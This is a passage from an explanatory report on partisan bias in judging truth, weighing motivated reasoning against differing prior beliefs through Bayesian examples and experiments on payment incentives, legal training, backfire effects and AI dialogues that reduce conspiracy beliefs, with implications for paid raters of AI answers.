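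None of the 15 measures reliably predicted the threshold gap, although Hubeny and colleagues had expected ten of them to. Some of these expectations came from the motivated reasoning account. For example, people with low self-esteem should have more need to protect their beliefs, and people who identify strongly with those who share their views should have more to lose by disagreeing with them. Other expectations came from the account based on prior beliefs, which implies that intellectually humble people should have a smaller gap and overconfident people a larger one.

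Open-minded thinking didn't reliably reduce the gap either, although psychologists originally thought of it as a remedy for this kind of bias. A developer who selected raters for reflection and open-mindedness might therefore get people with better judgment who were just as partisan.

Hubeny and colleagues suggest that both accounts may be incomplete, or that the traits they chose were only weakly related to the relevant motives and beliefs. The gap may also depend on the topic. A person can be certain about vaccines but unsure about taxes, or care about her party but not about public health, and a general personality test would not measure these differences.

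### What is still in dispute

Defenders of the inattention account can accept that the threshold gap exists and deny that it shows motivated reasoning. Pennycook and Rand have argued that someone with strong prior beliefs can reasonably doubt a headline that conflicts with them. The priors don't even have to be very strong. If *p* is the chance a judge gives beforehand that a headline is true, and she combines it with her impression by the rules of probability, her threshold will be

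c = −ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)] / d′

where ln is the natural logarithm. In the accuracy-prompt experiment, the average thresholds for judging truth were −0.23 for congruent headlines and 0.57 for incongruent ones. By this formula, a judge with average d′ would set those thresholds if she expected about 53% of the congruent headlines and 42% of the incongruent ones to be true. Such a small difference in expectations is enough because the headlines themselves gave so little indication of whether they were true. (The calculation assumes that she knows how unreliable her impressions are. If she trusts them too much, she would need stronger priors to produce the same gap.)

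The formula also predicts that, for given priors, people with a higher d′ should have a smaller gap, because they have better evidence and so rely less on what they expected. The experiments by Gawronski and colleagues don't clearly support this. The correlation between d′ and the gap for truth judgments ranged from −0.02 to 0.17, so people with a higher d′ had gaps that were about the same or perhaps slightly larger. But well-informed people may have both a higher d′ and stronger priors, which could hide the relationship.

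Defenders of motivated reasoning can reply that extra thinking doesn't shrink the gap, so inattention can't be its main cause. They can also say that motives needn't work through deliberate reasoning. Kahan and colleagues think people protect their identities through quick impressions as well as careful thought. A welcome headline might still feel right after four more seconds of thinking.

This reply makes the account harder to test. The account's most distinctive prediction was that better reasoners would be more partisan, and the evidence for that is weak. If motives mostly affect first impressions, their effects look much like the effects of prior beliefs. The consensus statement by van der Linden and colleagues describes the influence of prior beliefs as a kind of motivated cognition, which assumes an answer to the question in dispute.

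The best evidence for motives comes from research on what people share. Van der Linden and colleagues cite research in which people spread stories they knew to be false because they expected social rewards or because the stories helped their side. Prior beliefs can't explain this behavior, which shows that people have partisan reasons for what they say. But they might still judge the truth fairly in private.

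Asking people to think harder can't separate motives from prior beliefs, because either could leave the threshold gap unchanged. Researchers need to vary people's stake while holding their knowledge constant, for example by randomly assigning them to groups or paying them for correct answers.

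## Is it identity, or only different prior knowledge?

A judge can believe a welcome falsehood more than an unwelcome truth just because she had different expectations about the two claims, not because she wanted either to be true. *Bayes' rule*, the formula for revising a belief given new evidence, shows how.

The rule is easiest to use with odds. A judge who thinks a claim is 80% likely gives it odds of 80 to 20, or 4 to 1. The *likelihood ratio* measures the strength of the evidence. It is the chance of seeing that evidence if the claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. Then

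odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose a Democrat comes across a false claim that makes her party look good and a true one that makes the Republicans look good. From what she has read over the years, she thinks the first is 80% likely to be true and the second 20% likely. She then sees evidence against the first claim and evidence for the second.

| | Congruent falsehood | Incongruent truth |
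|---|---|---|
| Belief before | 80% (4 to 1) | 20% (1 to 4) |
| Evidence | 2 to 1 against | 2 to 1 for |
| New odds | 4 × ½ = 2 | ¼ × 2 = ½ |
| Belief after | 67% | 33% |

Both beliefs moved towards the truth by exactly as much as they should have, but she still believes the falsehood twice as strongly as the truth. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would bring both claims to 50%, and she would need a third to believe the truth more strongly. An experimenter who tested her after the first piece would find a large congruence effect, even though she had made no error of reasoning.

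A judge's expectations may be badly wrong, perhaps because of what she happened to read. In *Toward A Cognitive Science Of Beliefs*, Sommer, Musolino and Hemmer suggest that many beliefs that look irrational come from prior knowledge, and that people's behavior alone may not reveal where a belief came from. They find the first point encouraging, since it might make such beliefs easier to improve.

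Judges can also disagree about the likelihood ratio. Suppose two readers both think there is a 50% chance that a tax cut raised employment, and a newspaper reports that it did. One reader thinks the paper gets such things right 90% of the time, and the other thinks it does so 60% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 9 to 1 for the first reader and 1.5 to 1 for the second, so they end up 90% and 60% confident that the tax cut raised employment. If the paper is conservative and the more trusting reader is a Republican, this will look like partisanship, even though the readers differ only in how reliable they think the paper is.

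### Why common experiments can't separate the two

In *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) argue that two standard designs often fail to isolate political motives. In *Outcome Switching*, participants read about the same research methods, but some see a result that suits their politics and others see one that doesn't. In *Party Cues*, everyone gets the same information, endorsed by either their own party or the opposing one.

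Both designs use random assignment, which normally lets researchers identify what caused a difference. But to show that the motive caused it, the assignment must affect people's answers only through the motive, a condition called *excludability*. Tappin and colleagues argue that these designs often violate this condition because the assignment also changes other things that affect reasoning.

The gun-control tables used by Kahan and colleagues illustrate the problem with Outcome Switching. Swapping the column headings made the result less welcome to one side but also more surprising, and surprise alone could be reason enough to double-check it. Randomization ensures that the liberals who saw one table were, on average, like those who saw the other, but it can't separate the effect of an unwelcome result from the effect of a surprising one, because the swap changed both.

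In Party Cues, an endorsement can be useful information. Someone who sincerely thinks Democrats support better policies should think better of a policy when she learns that Democrats support it.

In the first study of *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025), an endorsement from a participant's own party affected her voting intention more than twice as much as a reason in favor of the policy. Participants also found reasons more persuasive when they fit what the participants already thought. Little and Nunnari point out that people who trust their party's judgment could show both patterns without motivated reasoning.

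### News that should change nothing

The economist Michael Thaler designed an experiment in which a judge's prior beliefs about the topic should make no difference. In *The Fake News Effect* (Thaler, 2020), about 1,000 Americans answered numerical questions. For one question, they read that there were 54 murders and manslaughters per million Americans in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, and estimated the rate in 2016. Participants gave guesses they thought were equally likely to be too high or too low.

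Each participant then read a message saying that the answer was greater or less than her guess. The message came from either "True News", which was always right, or "Fake News", which was always wrong. She had to estimate the probability that it came from True News, and accurate estimates improved her chance of a $10 bonus.

A Bayesian learns nothing from the message about its source. Since she thinks the answer is equally likely to be above or below her guess, True News and Fake News are equally likely to send her a "greater than" message. The likelihood ratio is 1, so she should trust a "greater than" message as much as a "less than" message. This holds even for a Republican who is sure that crime soared under Obama, because her guess already reflects that belief. If she guessed 80, she is judging whether the rate was above or below 80.

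People who preferred one party rated messages favorable to that party 9.1 percentage points more likely to come from True News than unfavorable messages. The average rating for all political messages was 57%, so participants gave favorable messages roughly a 62% chance and unfavorable ones roughly 53%. Thaler found the effect on eight of the nine political topics, and it was larger among stronger partisans. A preregistered replication with new participants a year later confirmed the main results.

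He also included neutral questions, such as the latitude of the center of the United States. Participants trusted welcome political messages about 4 points more than messages about neutral questions, and unwelcome ones about 5 points less. The motive therefore seems to increase belief in welcome messages and doubt about unwelcome ones by similar amounts.

On political topics, participants trusted false messages about 6 points more than true ones, which they didn't do on neutral topics. This happened because the false messages always encouraged people to move further from the right answer. For example, someone whose guess was too high would read that the answer was higher still, and she would like that message if she had guessed too high partly because she wanted a high answer. The experiment is unusual in tailoring false messages to people's errors, so the result doesn't mean that people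 generally trust falsehoods more than truths.

In Thaler's model, people reason as if they had received an extra signal in favor of what they want to believe. Probabilities of 62% and 53% correspond to odds of about 1.63 and 1.13, which would result if this imaginary signal multiplied the odds by 1.2 for welcome messages and divided them by 1.2 for unwelcome ones. In the earlier example, adding the signal would raise the Democrat's belief in the congruent falsehood from 67% to 71% and lower her belief in the incongruent truth from 33% to 29%. Most of the difference between the two would still come from her priors, although those were invented for the example.

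### Could the guesses have been slightly off?

Thaler's method depends on people reporting their guesses correctly. If participants really thought there was about a 55% chance that the answer lay on their party's side of their guess, Bayes' rule alone would produce the whole 9-point difference. That is a small error, but it would have to make people's guesses, on average, less favorable to their own parties than their actual beliefs.

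Thaler checked several ways this could have happened. Participants with lopsided beliefs might have reported something other than the midpoint, but the results were similar for guesses exactly halfway between participants' upper and lower bounds. Participants might also have guessed badly on purpose to make the messages easier to judge, but their scores were no different in the first round, before they knew about the messages.

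Seeing the question a second time may have made people think again and reach a more partisan answer, and this is harder to rule out. Thaler notes that participants spent almost the same time on welcome messages (14.6 seconds) as on unwelcome ones (14.8 seconds). That doesn't exclude this explanation, because a second look could move people's beliefs towards their party whichever message they had received.

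Some participants may also have given answers that favored their party without believing them. Thaler argues that such people would already have done this in their first guess and would have no reason to move further in the same direction. But the half of participants who got a chance to revise their guesses followed welcome messages more readily than unwelcome ones, which suggests that they believed what they said about the messages.

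### Does it matter when people learn which side they are on?

Little and Nunnari wanted a test that would work with ordinary political information, since few news reports compare the truth with the reader's own guess. Their test relies on the order of evidence, which doesn't change the final belief under Bayes' rule, just as 4 × ½ equals ½ × 4. But someone who wants her party to be right can slant her reading of the arguments only if she knows where her party stands. Learning her party's position first should therefore affect her final opinion more than learning it last.

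In the first study, participants considered real ballot propositions that had supporters and opponents in both parties. Little and Nunnari varied which party's endorsements participants saw, and whether these came before or after the reasons for and against. An endorsement from a participant's own party had no more influence when it came before the reasons than when it came after. Participants who saw it first were also no more likely to remember the reasons that agreed with it.

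The second study left out the parties and randomly assigned people to argue for or against a proposition. Some learned their side only after reading the information. Among these, people who had to argue for the proposition were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than people who had to argue against it. Among those who knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12%. Their opinions had begun to drift towards their assigned side while they were still reading, and this drift accounted for roughly half of the effect of knowing their side first, although the researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance.

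Little and Nunnari conclude that political motivated reasoning is less common than people think and may arise mainly when people are arguing. If so, it would be less of a problem in debates where the judge only listens. However, voters may have little reason to care which side is right about a proposition with support in both parties, whereas Thaler chose topics that partisans fight over. The test would also miss motivated reasoning if a participant who learns of her party's endorsement last reinterprets the arguments she has just read, because the order would then make little difference.

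### Distrust of the other party's sources

Bauer, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Group Identity and Belief Formation*, tested whether partisans distrust the other side only because they think it is less accurate. Participants guessed whether an urn contained more green or yellow marbles, with both equally likely at the start. They could learn from the guesses of Democrats or Republicans who had drawn marbles from the urn.

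Neither color made a party look better, and participants had no prior beliefs about the urn. Yet they gave guesses from their own party 33% more weight than guesses from the other party. Bauer and colleagues truthfully told half of the participants that Democrats and Republicans were equally accurate, but the favoritism persisted. Those participants may not have fully believed this or taken it in. If they did, something other than a belief about accuracy caused their favoritism. Bauer and colleagues attribute it to a preference for information from one's own group.

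This bias is about who is speaking, and a judge could have it without caring what the answer is. It was concentrated among people who also favored their own group when researchers assigned them to trivial ones and asked them to divide rewards between other people. That suggests some people are more sensitive than others to group membership of any kind, though the sources in the marble task were members of real parties.

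### Team Spain and Team Greece

In *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation*, Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026) replaced real party identities with ones that participants had acquired minutes earlier. They ran two experiments with a total of 1,411 American adults recruited through the online platform Prolific.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?* describes an experiment in which participants took a phony personality test that supposedly determined whether they belonged to Team Spain, Team Greece or no team. The researchers actually assigned them at random. Participants then judged whether statements were true or false. Some statements favored Spain, such as the claim that it has produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece, and others favored Greece.

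Random assignment controls for prior knowledge because the two teams should, on average, know the same amount about each country. Suppose 60% of Americans would accept the claim about Nobel Prizes if they had no team. If the teams had no effect, about 60% of each team would accept it too. Democrats and Republicans, by contrast, have spent years reading different news and listening to different people, so their prior knowledge may differ.

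Participants had lower acceptance thresholds for statements that favored their own team than for those that favored the other team. Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski found no difference in prior knowledge that could explain this. They concluded that the results support identity protection as a cause of partisan bias.

The experiment rules out different knowledge as the cause more convincingly than it establishes identity protection. A person who has just read that she belongs with Spain may find it easier to think of Spanish writers and scientists, even if she knows as many Greek ones. She may also assume that a country matching her personality shares her good qualities. Either could make favorable statements about Spain seem more plausible to her, even if she has no wish to defend the team. Other participants may have just played along. Motivation is still a natural explanation, since people often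 favor groups that mean very little to them, but a threshold shift alone can't show whether participants wanted the statements to be true or found them more plausible.

### How much of real partisan bias could be motive?

With real parties, there is a large gap between people's thresholds for judging politically congruent and incongruent headlines true. Excluding stable differences between people, congruence explained 59% of the variation in thresholds in Gawronski and colleagues' first experiment and 50% in their third. If individual gaps follow a bell curve, these figures imply that about 88% and 84% of participants, respectively, had a lower threshold for congruent headlines. The Association for Psychological Science reports the direction of the shift for invented teams but not its size, so we can't tell from its report how that shift compares with the gap for real parties.

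Even an exact comparison wouldn't show how much of real partisan bias comes from motive rather than prior knowledge. If the invented teams produced a gap a quarter as large as the real parties did, motive could still account for more or less than a quarter of partisan bias. It could account for more because people care far more about their party than about a team from a personality quiz. It could account for less because partisans may know enough about a political story to resist the answer they would like, whereas most Americans probably know so little about how many Nobel Prizes Spain and Greece have won that a slight preference can change their answer.

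Thaler's experiment used real partisans, so it allows another rough comparison. By the earlier calculation, priors alone could produce the 0.80 threshold gap in Gawronski and colleagues' accuracy-prompt experiment if the odds for congruent headlines started about 1.6 times as high as those for incongruent ones. But the motive Thaler measured made the odds for welcome messages about 1.45 times as high as those for unwelcome ones. If it affected headlines as strongly, it would produce a gap of about 0.67 by itself.

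This calculation applies a result from one experiment to another with different materials and participants. Like the calculation about priors, it also assumes that judges know how unreliable their impressions of the headlines are. But it does show that either a modest motive or a modest difference in expectations could explain most of the gap, so adding up plausible causes won't tell us how much each contributes.

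Identity and prior knowledge may not be separate causes. Thaler suggests that people's current beliefs partly reflect earlier motivated reasoning, and he uses this to explain why they trusted messages that reinforced their mistakes. A Republican might doubt a story because of a sincere belief about crime that she formed years ago because she wanted it to be true. Beliefs can also shape identity, since people may join a party because they find its claims convincing. Researchers who measure a judge's prior belief just before showing her the evidence will treat that belief as knowledge, regardless of how she formed it.

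## Do payment and professional training make judges neutral?

Whatever the source of a judge's leanings, she may be able to set them aside if she is paid for correct answers or has professional training in impartial judgment. She still has a stake in the answer, but payment gives her a competing incentive to be right, and training may teach her to keep her preferences out of the verdict.

### Do people believe what they tell pollsters?

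In American surveys, supporters of the president's party often describe the economy as healthier than his opponents do. Some of them may not believe what they say. *Expressive responding* means stating a belief to support one's side, whether or not one holds it. The "cheerleading" described earlier is the clearest case.

Paying for correct answers can expose expressive responding, in which people support their party by giving answers they don't believe. Suppose a Republican knows that unemployment fell under a Democratic president but likes to say that it rose. If a correct answer earns a dollar, she forgoes the dollar by saying that unemployment rose. Another Republican, who sincerely believes that it rose, will say so with or without payment, because she expects that answer to earn the dollar. The part of the gap between the parties' answers that disappears under payment therefore roughly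 measures how much of the gap was insincere.

In *You Cannot be Serious*, Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) tested payment and on-screen appeals for accuracy in two nationally representative surveys about the economy. Both significantly reduced partisan differences in the answers.

Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, also paid people for answering "don't know". This gives people who have no idea a reason to say so instead of picking whatever flatters their party. If a correct answer earns a dollar, a wrong one nothing and "don't know" 60 cents, someone who wants the money should answer only if she is at least 60% sure. Small payments of this kind sharply reduced the gap between Democrats and Republicans, and people often recognized that they didn't know. Bullock and colleagues concluded that the apparent gap in factual beliefs "may be more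 illusory than real".

However, *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading* (Dolan, 2020) describes research in the *American Journal of Political Science* that found partisans' differences in belief to be mostly genuine.

The measure is rough in both directions. Payment may also make people think harder, look things up or guess what the experimenter considers true, so the part of the gap that disappears may not all be cheering. The part that remains may still reflect motive, since people who have talked themselves into a belief will sincerely bet on it.

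### Familiar headlines and unfamiliar findings

Two more recent sets of experiments seem to disagree about how much payment helps.

In *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information* (2023), Rathje, Roozenbeek and colleagues showed Americans 16 headlines that had circulated online, usually with the outlet's name. Eight favored Democrats and eight favored Republicans, and half of each group were true. Some participants could earn a dollar for correctly judging at least 15 headlines, or 50 cents for at least 13.

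*Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives* describes three experiments by Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2024) with 1,344 liberals and conservatives in total. To create claims that participants would not have seen before, the researchers summarized 20 politically charged findings from academic journals and reversed half of them. In the second experiment, participants gained $1.50 for each correct answer and lost $1.50 for each wrong one.

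The table gives the percentage of each kind of claim that participants accepted. The headline figures pool the paid and unpaid groups from four experiments (2,092 people). The figures for new findings come from the $1.50 experiment (402 people).

| Kind of claim | Headlines, unpaid | Headlines, paid | New findings, unpaid | New findings, paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congruent truth | 62% | 67% | 63% | 64% |
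| Congruent falsehood | 32% | 31% | 51% | 45% |
| Incongruent truth | 37% | 52% | 33% | 39% |
| Incongruent falsehood | 12% | 16% | 20% | 23% |

Rathje and colleagues emphasize how much of the congruence effect comes from motivation, while Stein and his colleagues emphasize how much of it survives payment. But the reductions they found are similar. Payment cut the congruence effect by about 30% for the headlines and by 22% for the new findings. In Stein's first experiment, where each answer was worth only ten cents, the reduction was 34%. (That experiment recruited from a different website, so it doesn't show that larger payments work less well.)

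The practical results differed, though. With the headlines, payment mainly increased belief in unwelcome truths, which had been believed slightly more often than welcome falsehoods and were now 20 points ahead. With the new findings, participants still believed welcome falsehoods more often than unwelcome truths, even with $3 at stake on each decision. The remaining bias cost them an average of $7.20 each.

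Paid participants became better at telling true unwelcome headlines from false ones. They may also have relaxed their standard for unwelcome headlines because they suspected they had been too harsh, but that alone can't explain the results. If they had only relaxed their standard, enough to raise their acceptance of the false headlines from 12% to 16%, they would have accepted about 43% of the true ones. They accepted 52%.

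To do that, they must have had useful information that they weren't using when unpaid. They might have remembered the event, or recognized the outlet as reliable despite disliking it. In one experiment, Rathje and colleagues removed the outlets' names from some participants' headlines. Among those participants, payment had no significant effect on belief in unwelcome truths, but the experiment was too small to establish that removing the names was the reason.

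Someone judging a new finding has no such memory, so she has to judge its plausibility from her other beliefs. If those beliefs favour her party, so will her best guess, and offering her money doesn't give her any new information. This would explain why payment has had some of its largest effects on answers about economic statistics and other facts that people could already have learned from the news. But the headline experiments also differed from Stein's in their payments and in showing outlets' names, so we can't be sure that familiarity explains the difference in results.

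Stein's third experiment tested whether participants were confident or were only using their politics to break ties. Calling a statement false always earned nothing, and the researchers varied what participants could win or lose by calling it true. In the strictest version, they gained $0.50 if it was true and lost $1.50 if it was false. If *p* is the chance that the statement is true, calling it true pays off on average only when

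0.5 × *p* > 1.5 × (1 − *p*), or *p* > 75%.

In the most lenient version, with the amounts reversed, the break-even point was 25%. Payment in the strict version reduced the partisan gap by 39% for true statements and 44% for false ones, but the gap should have mostly vanished if people were only breaking ties. The researchers concluded that participants were often confident in their mistaken beliefs. But the strict version produced the largest reductions, so a few of the partisan answers may have been guesses.

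Participants in the study may have answered as they thought a social scientist would, in which case the real beliefs of liberals and conservatives were even further apart than their answers. Some of the findings they were asked about may also be wrong or out of date. For example, a statement that the number of undocumented migrants had declined was no longer true by the time the study came out. Such errors would affect the estimate of how well people recognize the truth, but not of how far liberals and conservatives disagree.

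### Paying people to please their own side

Rathje and colleagues also tested the opposite incentive by offering some participants up to a dollar for correctly predicting which headlines members of their own party would like. These participants made this prediction about each headline before judging its accuracy, and they were not paid for the accuracy judgments.

The task seems to have made participants slightly worse at telling true headlines from false ones. They accepted 1.78 more true headlines than false ones, compared with 2.02 in the control group. That difference wasn't significant by itself, but the effect of the task was significant across the whole experiment. The task didn't strengthen participants' tendency to believe news that suited their party, but they did become more willing to share it.

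Thinking about what their allies would like did the clearest harm to participants who could earn money both for accuracy and for predicting their party's reaction. They accepted 46% of unwelcome truths, compared with 56% for participants paid only for accuracy and 38% for unpaid participants. The prediction task therefore removed about half of the benefit of paying for accuracy.

### Judges, lawyers and law students

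Dan Kahan, who led the study of skin cream and gun control, also tested people whose profession requires them to be neutral. In *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?* (2016), Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues gave two legal problems to 253 American state judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public.

In the first problem, the law forbade leaving "junk" or "debris" in a wildlife preserve. The defendants had left 400 refillable water containers in a desert preserve on the Mexican border. Half of the participants read that the defendants were aid workers who had left the water for people entering the country illegally. The other half read that the defendants were construction workers who had left it to drink while building a fence to keep such people out.

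In the second problem, a police officer had warned a family planning center that a job applicant was secretly an activist from the other side of the abortion debate. The center either gave out information on abortion services or counseled women against abortion. The law made it a crime to "knowingly violate" a ban on disclosing police information. Participants had to decide whether the officer was guilty if he hadn't known about the ban.

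Both laws were ambiguous, but a person's politics had no bearing on what they meant. If people with a given outlook ruled differently depending on who the parties were, that would be evidence of bias. Kahan and colleagues measured outlook with four questions about equality and government interference. Among members of the public with a hierarchical and individualistic outlook, 77% thought the aid workers had broken the law, but only 41% thought the construction workers had. Among those with the opposite outlook, the figures were 52% and 74%.

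The table shows how much more likely each group was to find a violation when that ruling fit their outlook than when it conflicted with it, averaged over the two problems.

| Group | Effect of outlook (percentage points) | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 22 | ±6 |
| Law students | 12 | ±14 |
| Lawyers | 2 | ±14 |
| Judges | −5 | ±12 |

Judges and lawyers showed no sign of the bias, and large majorities of both agreed on how to rule. The margins of error are consistent with a small effect, up to about 7 points for judges, but not with one as large as the public's. The results for students are too imprecise to show whether they were affected.

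Kahan and colleagues attribute this to what the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn called "situation sense". On this view, lawyers learn from experience to recognize types of cases, much as chess players learn to recognize positions, so they focus on the features that matter legally. Practice in ignoring one's own sympathies can't be the main explanation, because lawyers, who are supposed to take sides, did about as well as judges.

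Participants also rated how serious risks such as global warming and marijuana legalization were. Here the judges and lawyers were divided along the same cultural lines as the public. Kahan and colleagues conclude that professional training protects people from bias only when they are doing the kind of reasoning they trained for.

The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is weaker. The legal problems were part of an experiment, but the risk questions only surveyed opinions. Participants saw no evidence about global warming, and the researchers didn't vary which answer suited participants' views. Judges may have disagreed because they had different prior knowledge or values. The survey shows that legal training doesn't stop people from having partisan opinions, but a judge with such opinions might still assess a new climate study fairly.

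The legal problems also had no factually correct answer, whereas a headline can be true or false. The experiment measured neutrality, and people can be neutral and still wrong. In research by Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie, judges ruled differently depending on whether a party was sympathetic. Kahan and colleagues suggest that this reflects a shared professional sense of what the law requires, since judges with different politics reached the same rulings. But the judges would also have agreed if they had simply felt the same sympathy.

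In an earlier study by Redding and Reppucci, which Kahan and colleagues describe, judges' politics did not affect whether they admitted evidence about whether the death penalty deters crime, but did affect whether they found it constitutional. Kahan and colleagues argue that constitutional questions legitimately involve values. That may clear the judges of bias, but it also means that rulings on such questions will depend on which judge hears the case.

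### What to expect of paid raters

Someone who earns a fixed amount for comparing two AI answers has no financial reason to prefer the true one. To pay her for accuracy, the developer needs to know which answer is true for at least some questions. Paying her for agreeing with other raters is easier, but if most of them share her politics, it rewards her for predicting what her own side will like.

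Where accuracy payments are possible, the earlier model of two-sided arguments gives a rough estimate of their effect. With the acceptance rates for headlines, a rater would choose an unwelcome truth over a welcome falsehood about 54% of the time when unpaid and 65% when paid. With the rates for new findings, the figures are 37% and 46%, so even a paid rater would choose the welcome falsehood slightly more often than the unwelcome truth.

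So payment should help most with claims that raters already know something about or can quickly check. Instructions may help there too. Rathje and colleagues told some people that accuracy matters and promised them feedback, but offered them no money. Acceptance of unwelcome truths rose from 35% to 44%, compared with 49% for people offered money. For claims that are new to raters, a developer would probably gain more by giving them relevant evidence than by raising the bonus.

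Training looks more promising for questions about whether an answer follows a rule, such as a written policy, because the judges and lawyers did well on a similar task. But they had years of practice, while the law students had completed at least one semester. It is unclear from the students' results whether that much training helps at all, so a few hours with a rating manual may not do much. A lawyer who rates legal answers impartially may also be as partisan as anyone else on questions about the climate.

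## Does good evidence still move people who dislike the answer?

Giving judges evidence helps only if they respond to it when it favors the side they oppose. To test this, researchers have to measure how far beliefs move as well as where they end up. Suppose one person thinks there is an 80% chance that the death penalty deters murder, and another thinks the chance is 20%. Both read a study whose results are twice as likely if the death penalty does not deter murder as if it does. By Bayes' rule, the first person should drop to 67% and the second to 11%. They still disagree by 56 points, compared with 60 before, so a researcher who questioned them only afterwards might think the first person had ignored the study.

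If the believer had become more confident after reading the study, the study would have *backfired*. When two groups see the same evidence and end up further apart, their opinions have *polarized*.

### Two studies of the death penalty

The best-known experiment on polarization is in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979), and Edwards and Smith later tried to explain it with their disconfirmation model. The participants were 48 undergraduates who supported or opposed capital punishment. Each student read about two supposed studies, one that seemed to confirm their belief about whether the death penalty deters crime and one that seemed to contradict it.

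Supporters and opponents of capital punishment each found the study on their own side more convincing. After reading the same mixed evidence, supporters said they were more in favor of capital punishment and opponents said they were more against it. On this evidence, showing both sides the same research could make their disagreement worse.

However, the students reported their own changes of opinion, which is hard to do accurately. A supporter who has just found several faults in the opposing study may infer that she is more in favor than before. She may also use a question about how her opinion has changed to say which side she is on.

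Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) ran four further studies with essays on two controversial issues. Participants again judged the essays by their existing views, and supporters and opponents of capital punishment again reported moving further apart. These self-reports have therefore been replicated, but they may still be inaccurate.

Some of what researchers called polarization may also have been people forming an opinion for the first time. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) distinguishes between people whose moderate opinion becomes extreme and people who had no opinion and form a moderate one. Mixed evidence sometimes made moderate opinions more extreme, but not often.

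Benoît and Dubra (2016) argue in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization* that even real polarization wouldn't prove that people had been unfair to the evidence. Like the two readers who trusted a newspaper to different degrees, people who trust different research methods can reasonably disagree more after reading the same two studies.

### Biased ratings without polarization

Bardolph and Coulson (2017), in *Belief Updating and Argument Evaluation*, measured people's opinions before and after they read arguments, rather than relying on them to report how their opinions had changed. They asked 124 students about six issues, including abortion, animal testing and the death penalty. Each student then read six arguments for a position on one issue, six against a position on another, and three on each side of a third.

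The students, especially those with the most extreme opinions, rated arguments they agreed with as better. But their opinions still moved with the evidence. On average, they became more favorable to a position after reading arguments for it, less favorable after reading arguments against it, and hardly changed after reading a mixture.

Bardolph and Coulson found no sign that this last average hid supporters and opponents moving apart by equal amounts. If anything, people with extreme opinions drifted towards the middle, even on issues they had read nothing about. Some drift is likely whenever people answer similar questions twice, because a milder answer tends to follow an unusually extreme one. Students with strong convictions mostly kept their opinions.

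People can evidently be somewhat moved by an argument they think is weak. Bardolph and Coulson regard their results as strong evidence that people update in a Bayesian way, but they tested only the direction of the change. A student who moved one step when the arguments justified three would have passed their test. Opinions also moved further towards arguments that students rated highly. Since students gave higher ratings to arguments they already agreed with, biased ratings could still have skewed their opinions by too little to show up in an experiment of this size.

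### The search for backfire

In 2010, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that conservatives who read that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more convinced that such weapons had been found. The result suggested that correcting political falsehoods could be worse than leaving them alone. But when other researchers tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people, none backfired, even though the researchers had deliberately included polarized issues where backfire seemed most likely.

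*Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2018) looked for the same effect in three experiments, two on the online marketplace Mechanical Turk and one with a nationally representative sample. To show backlash, researchers need to estimate what people would have believed without the information, which they can do by randomly choosing who sees it. Guess and Coppock found no backlash, even in conditions where theories predicted it. *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)* lists eight corrections to the paper, but the effects in all three experiments are still in the direction the information supports.

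Coppock argues that new information generally moves opposing groups in the same direction and by about the same amount. If it raises support for a policy from 70% to 75% in one party and from 30% to 35% in the other, it has persuaded people in both, but the parties are still 40 points apart. Persistent disagreement therefore doesn't show that either side ignores evidence.

These experiments compare group averages, so a few people could react against the information while most accept it. Van der Linden and colleagues describe backfire as fairly rare, so they don't rule out such cases.

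Parallel updating doesn't rule out motivated reasoning either. In Thaler's experiment on true and fake news sources, people reasoned as if they had an extra signal of about 1.2 to 1 in favor of the welcome answer. Someone with that bias would treat unwelcome evidence of 2 to 1 as if it were about 1.7 to 1. Her beliefs would move in the right direction but not far enough, and researchers could detect the shortfall only if they knew how strong the evidence was.

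### Talking conspiracy believers out of their theories

Conspiracy theories should be a hard test for evidence, because many psychologists think that people believe them to satisfy a need for certainty or control, or to protect their place in a group. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that believers had never heard good answers to their own reasons for believing. Believers often know more about their theory than the skeptics who argue with them, and a general rebuttal may miss the evidence that convinced a particular person.

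Each participant described a conspiracy theory she believed and her reasons. The language model GPT-4 Turbo summarized the theory in a short statement, and she rated her confidence in it from 0 ("definitely false") to 100 ("definitely true"). The model then tried to persuade her that the theory was false, responding to her specific reasons over three rounds that took about eight minutes in total. A control group discussed a neutral topic with the model.

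In the first study, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group, and in the second, by 12.3 points more. The effect in the first study had not noticeably faded when the researchers contacted participants again after ten days and after two months.

The effect was smaller for people who said the theory was important to their worldview, the study's closest measure of how much they had at stake. Those who gave the highest rating still shifted, but by only 5.8 points, with a margin of error of 5.5.

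Most people also stayed on the same side of the question. In the first study, 27% of those who heard the AI's case ended up rating their theory below 50, the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group.

These figures come from the original analysis, which the researchers have since corrected. Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, explains that the researchers had found inconsistencies in how they applied their screening criteria. They maintained that the findings held up on reanalysis, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. The corrected archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, updated in September 2026, has 2,044 believers in the main analyses instead of 2,190, but the overall reduction in belief is still about 20% and still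 persists at two months. The figures for each study are best treated as approximate.

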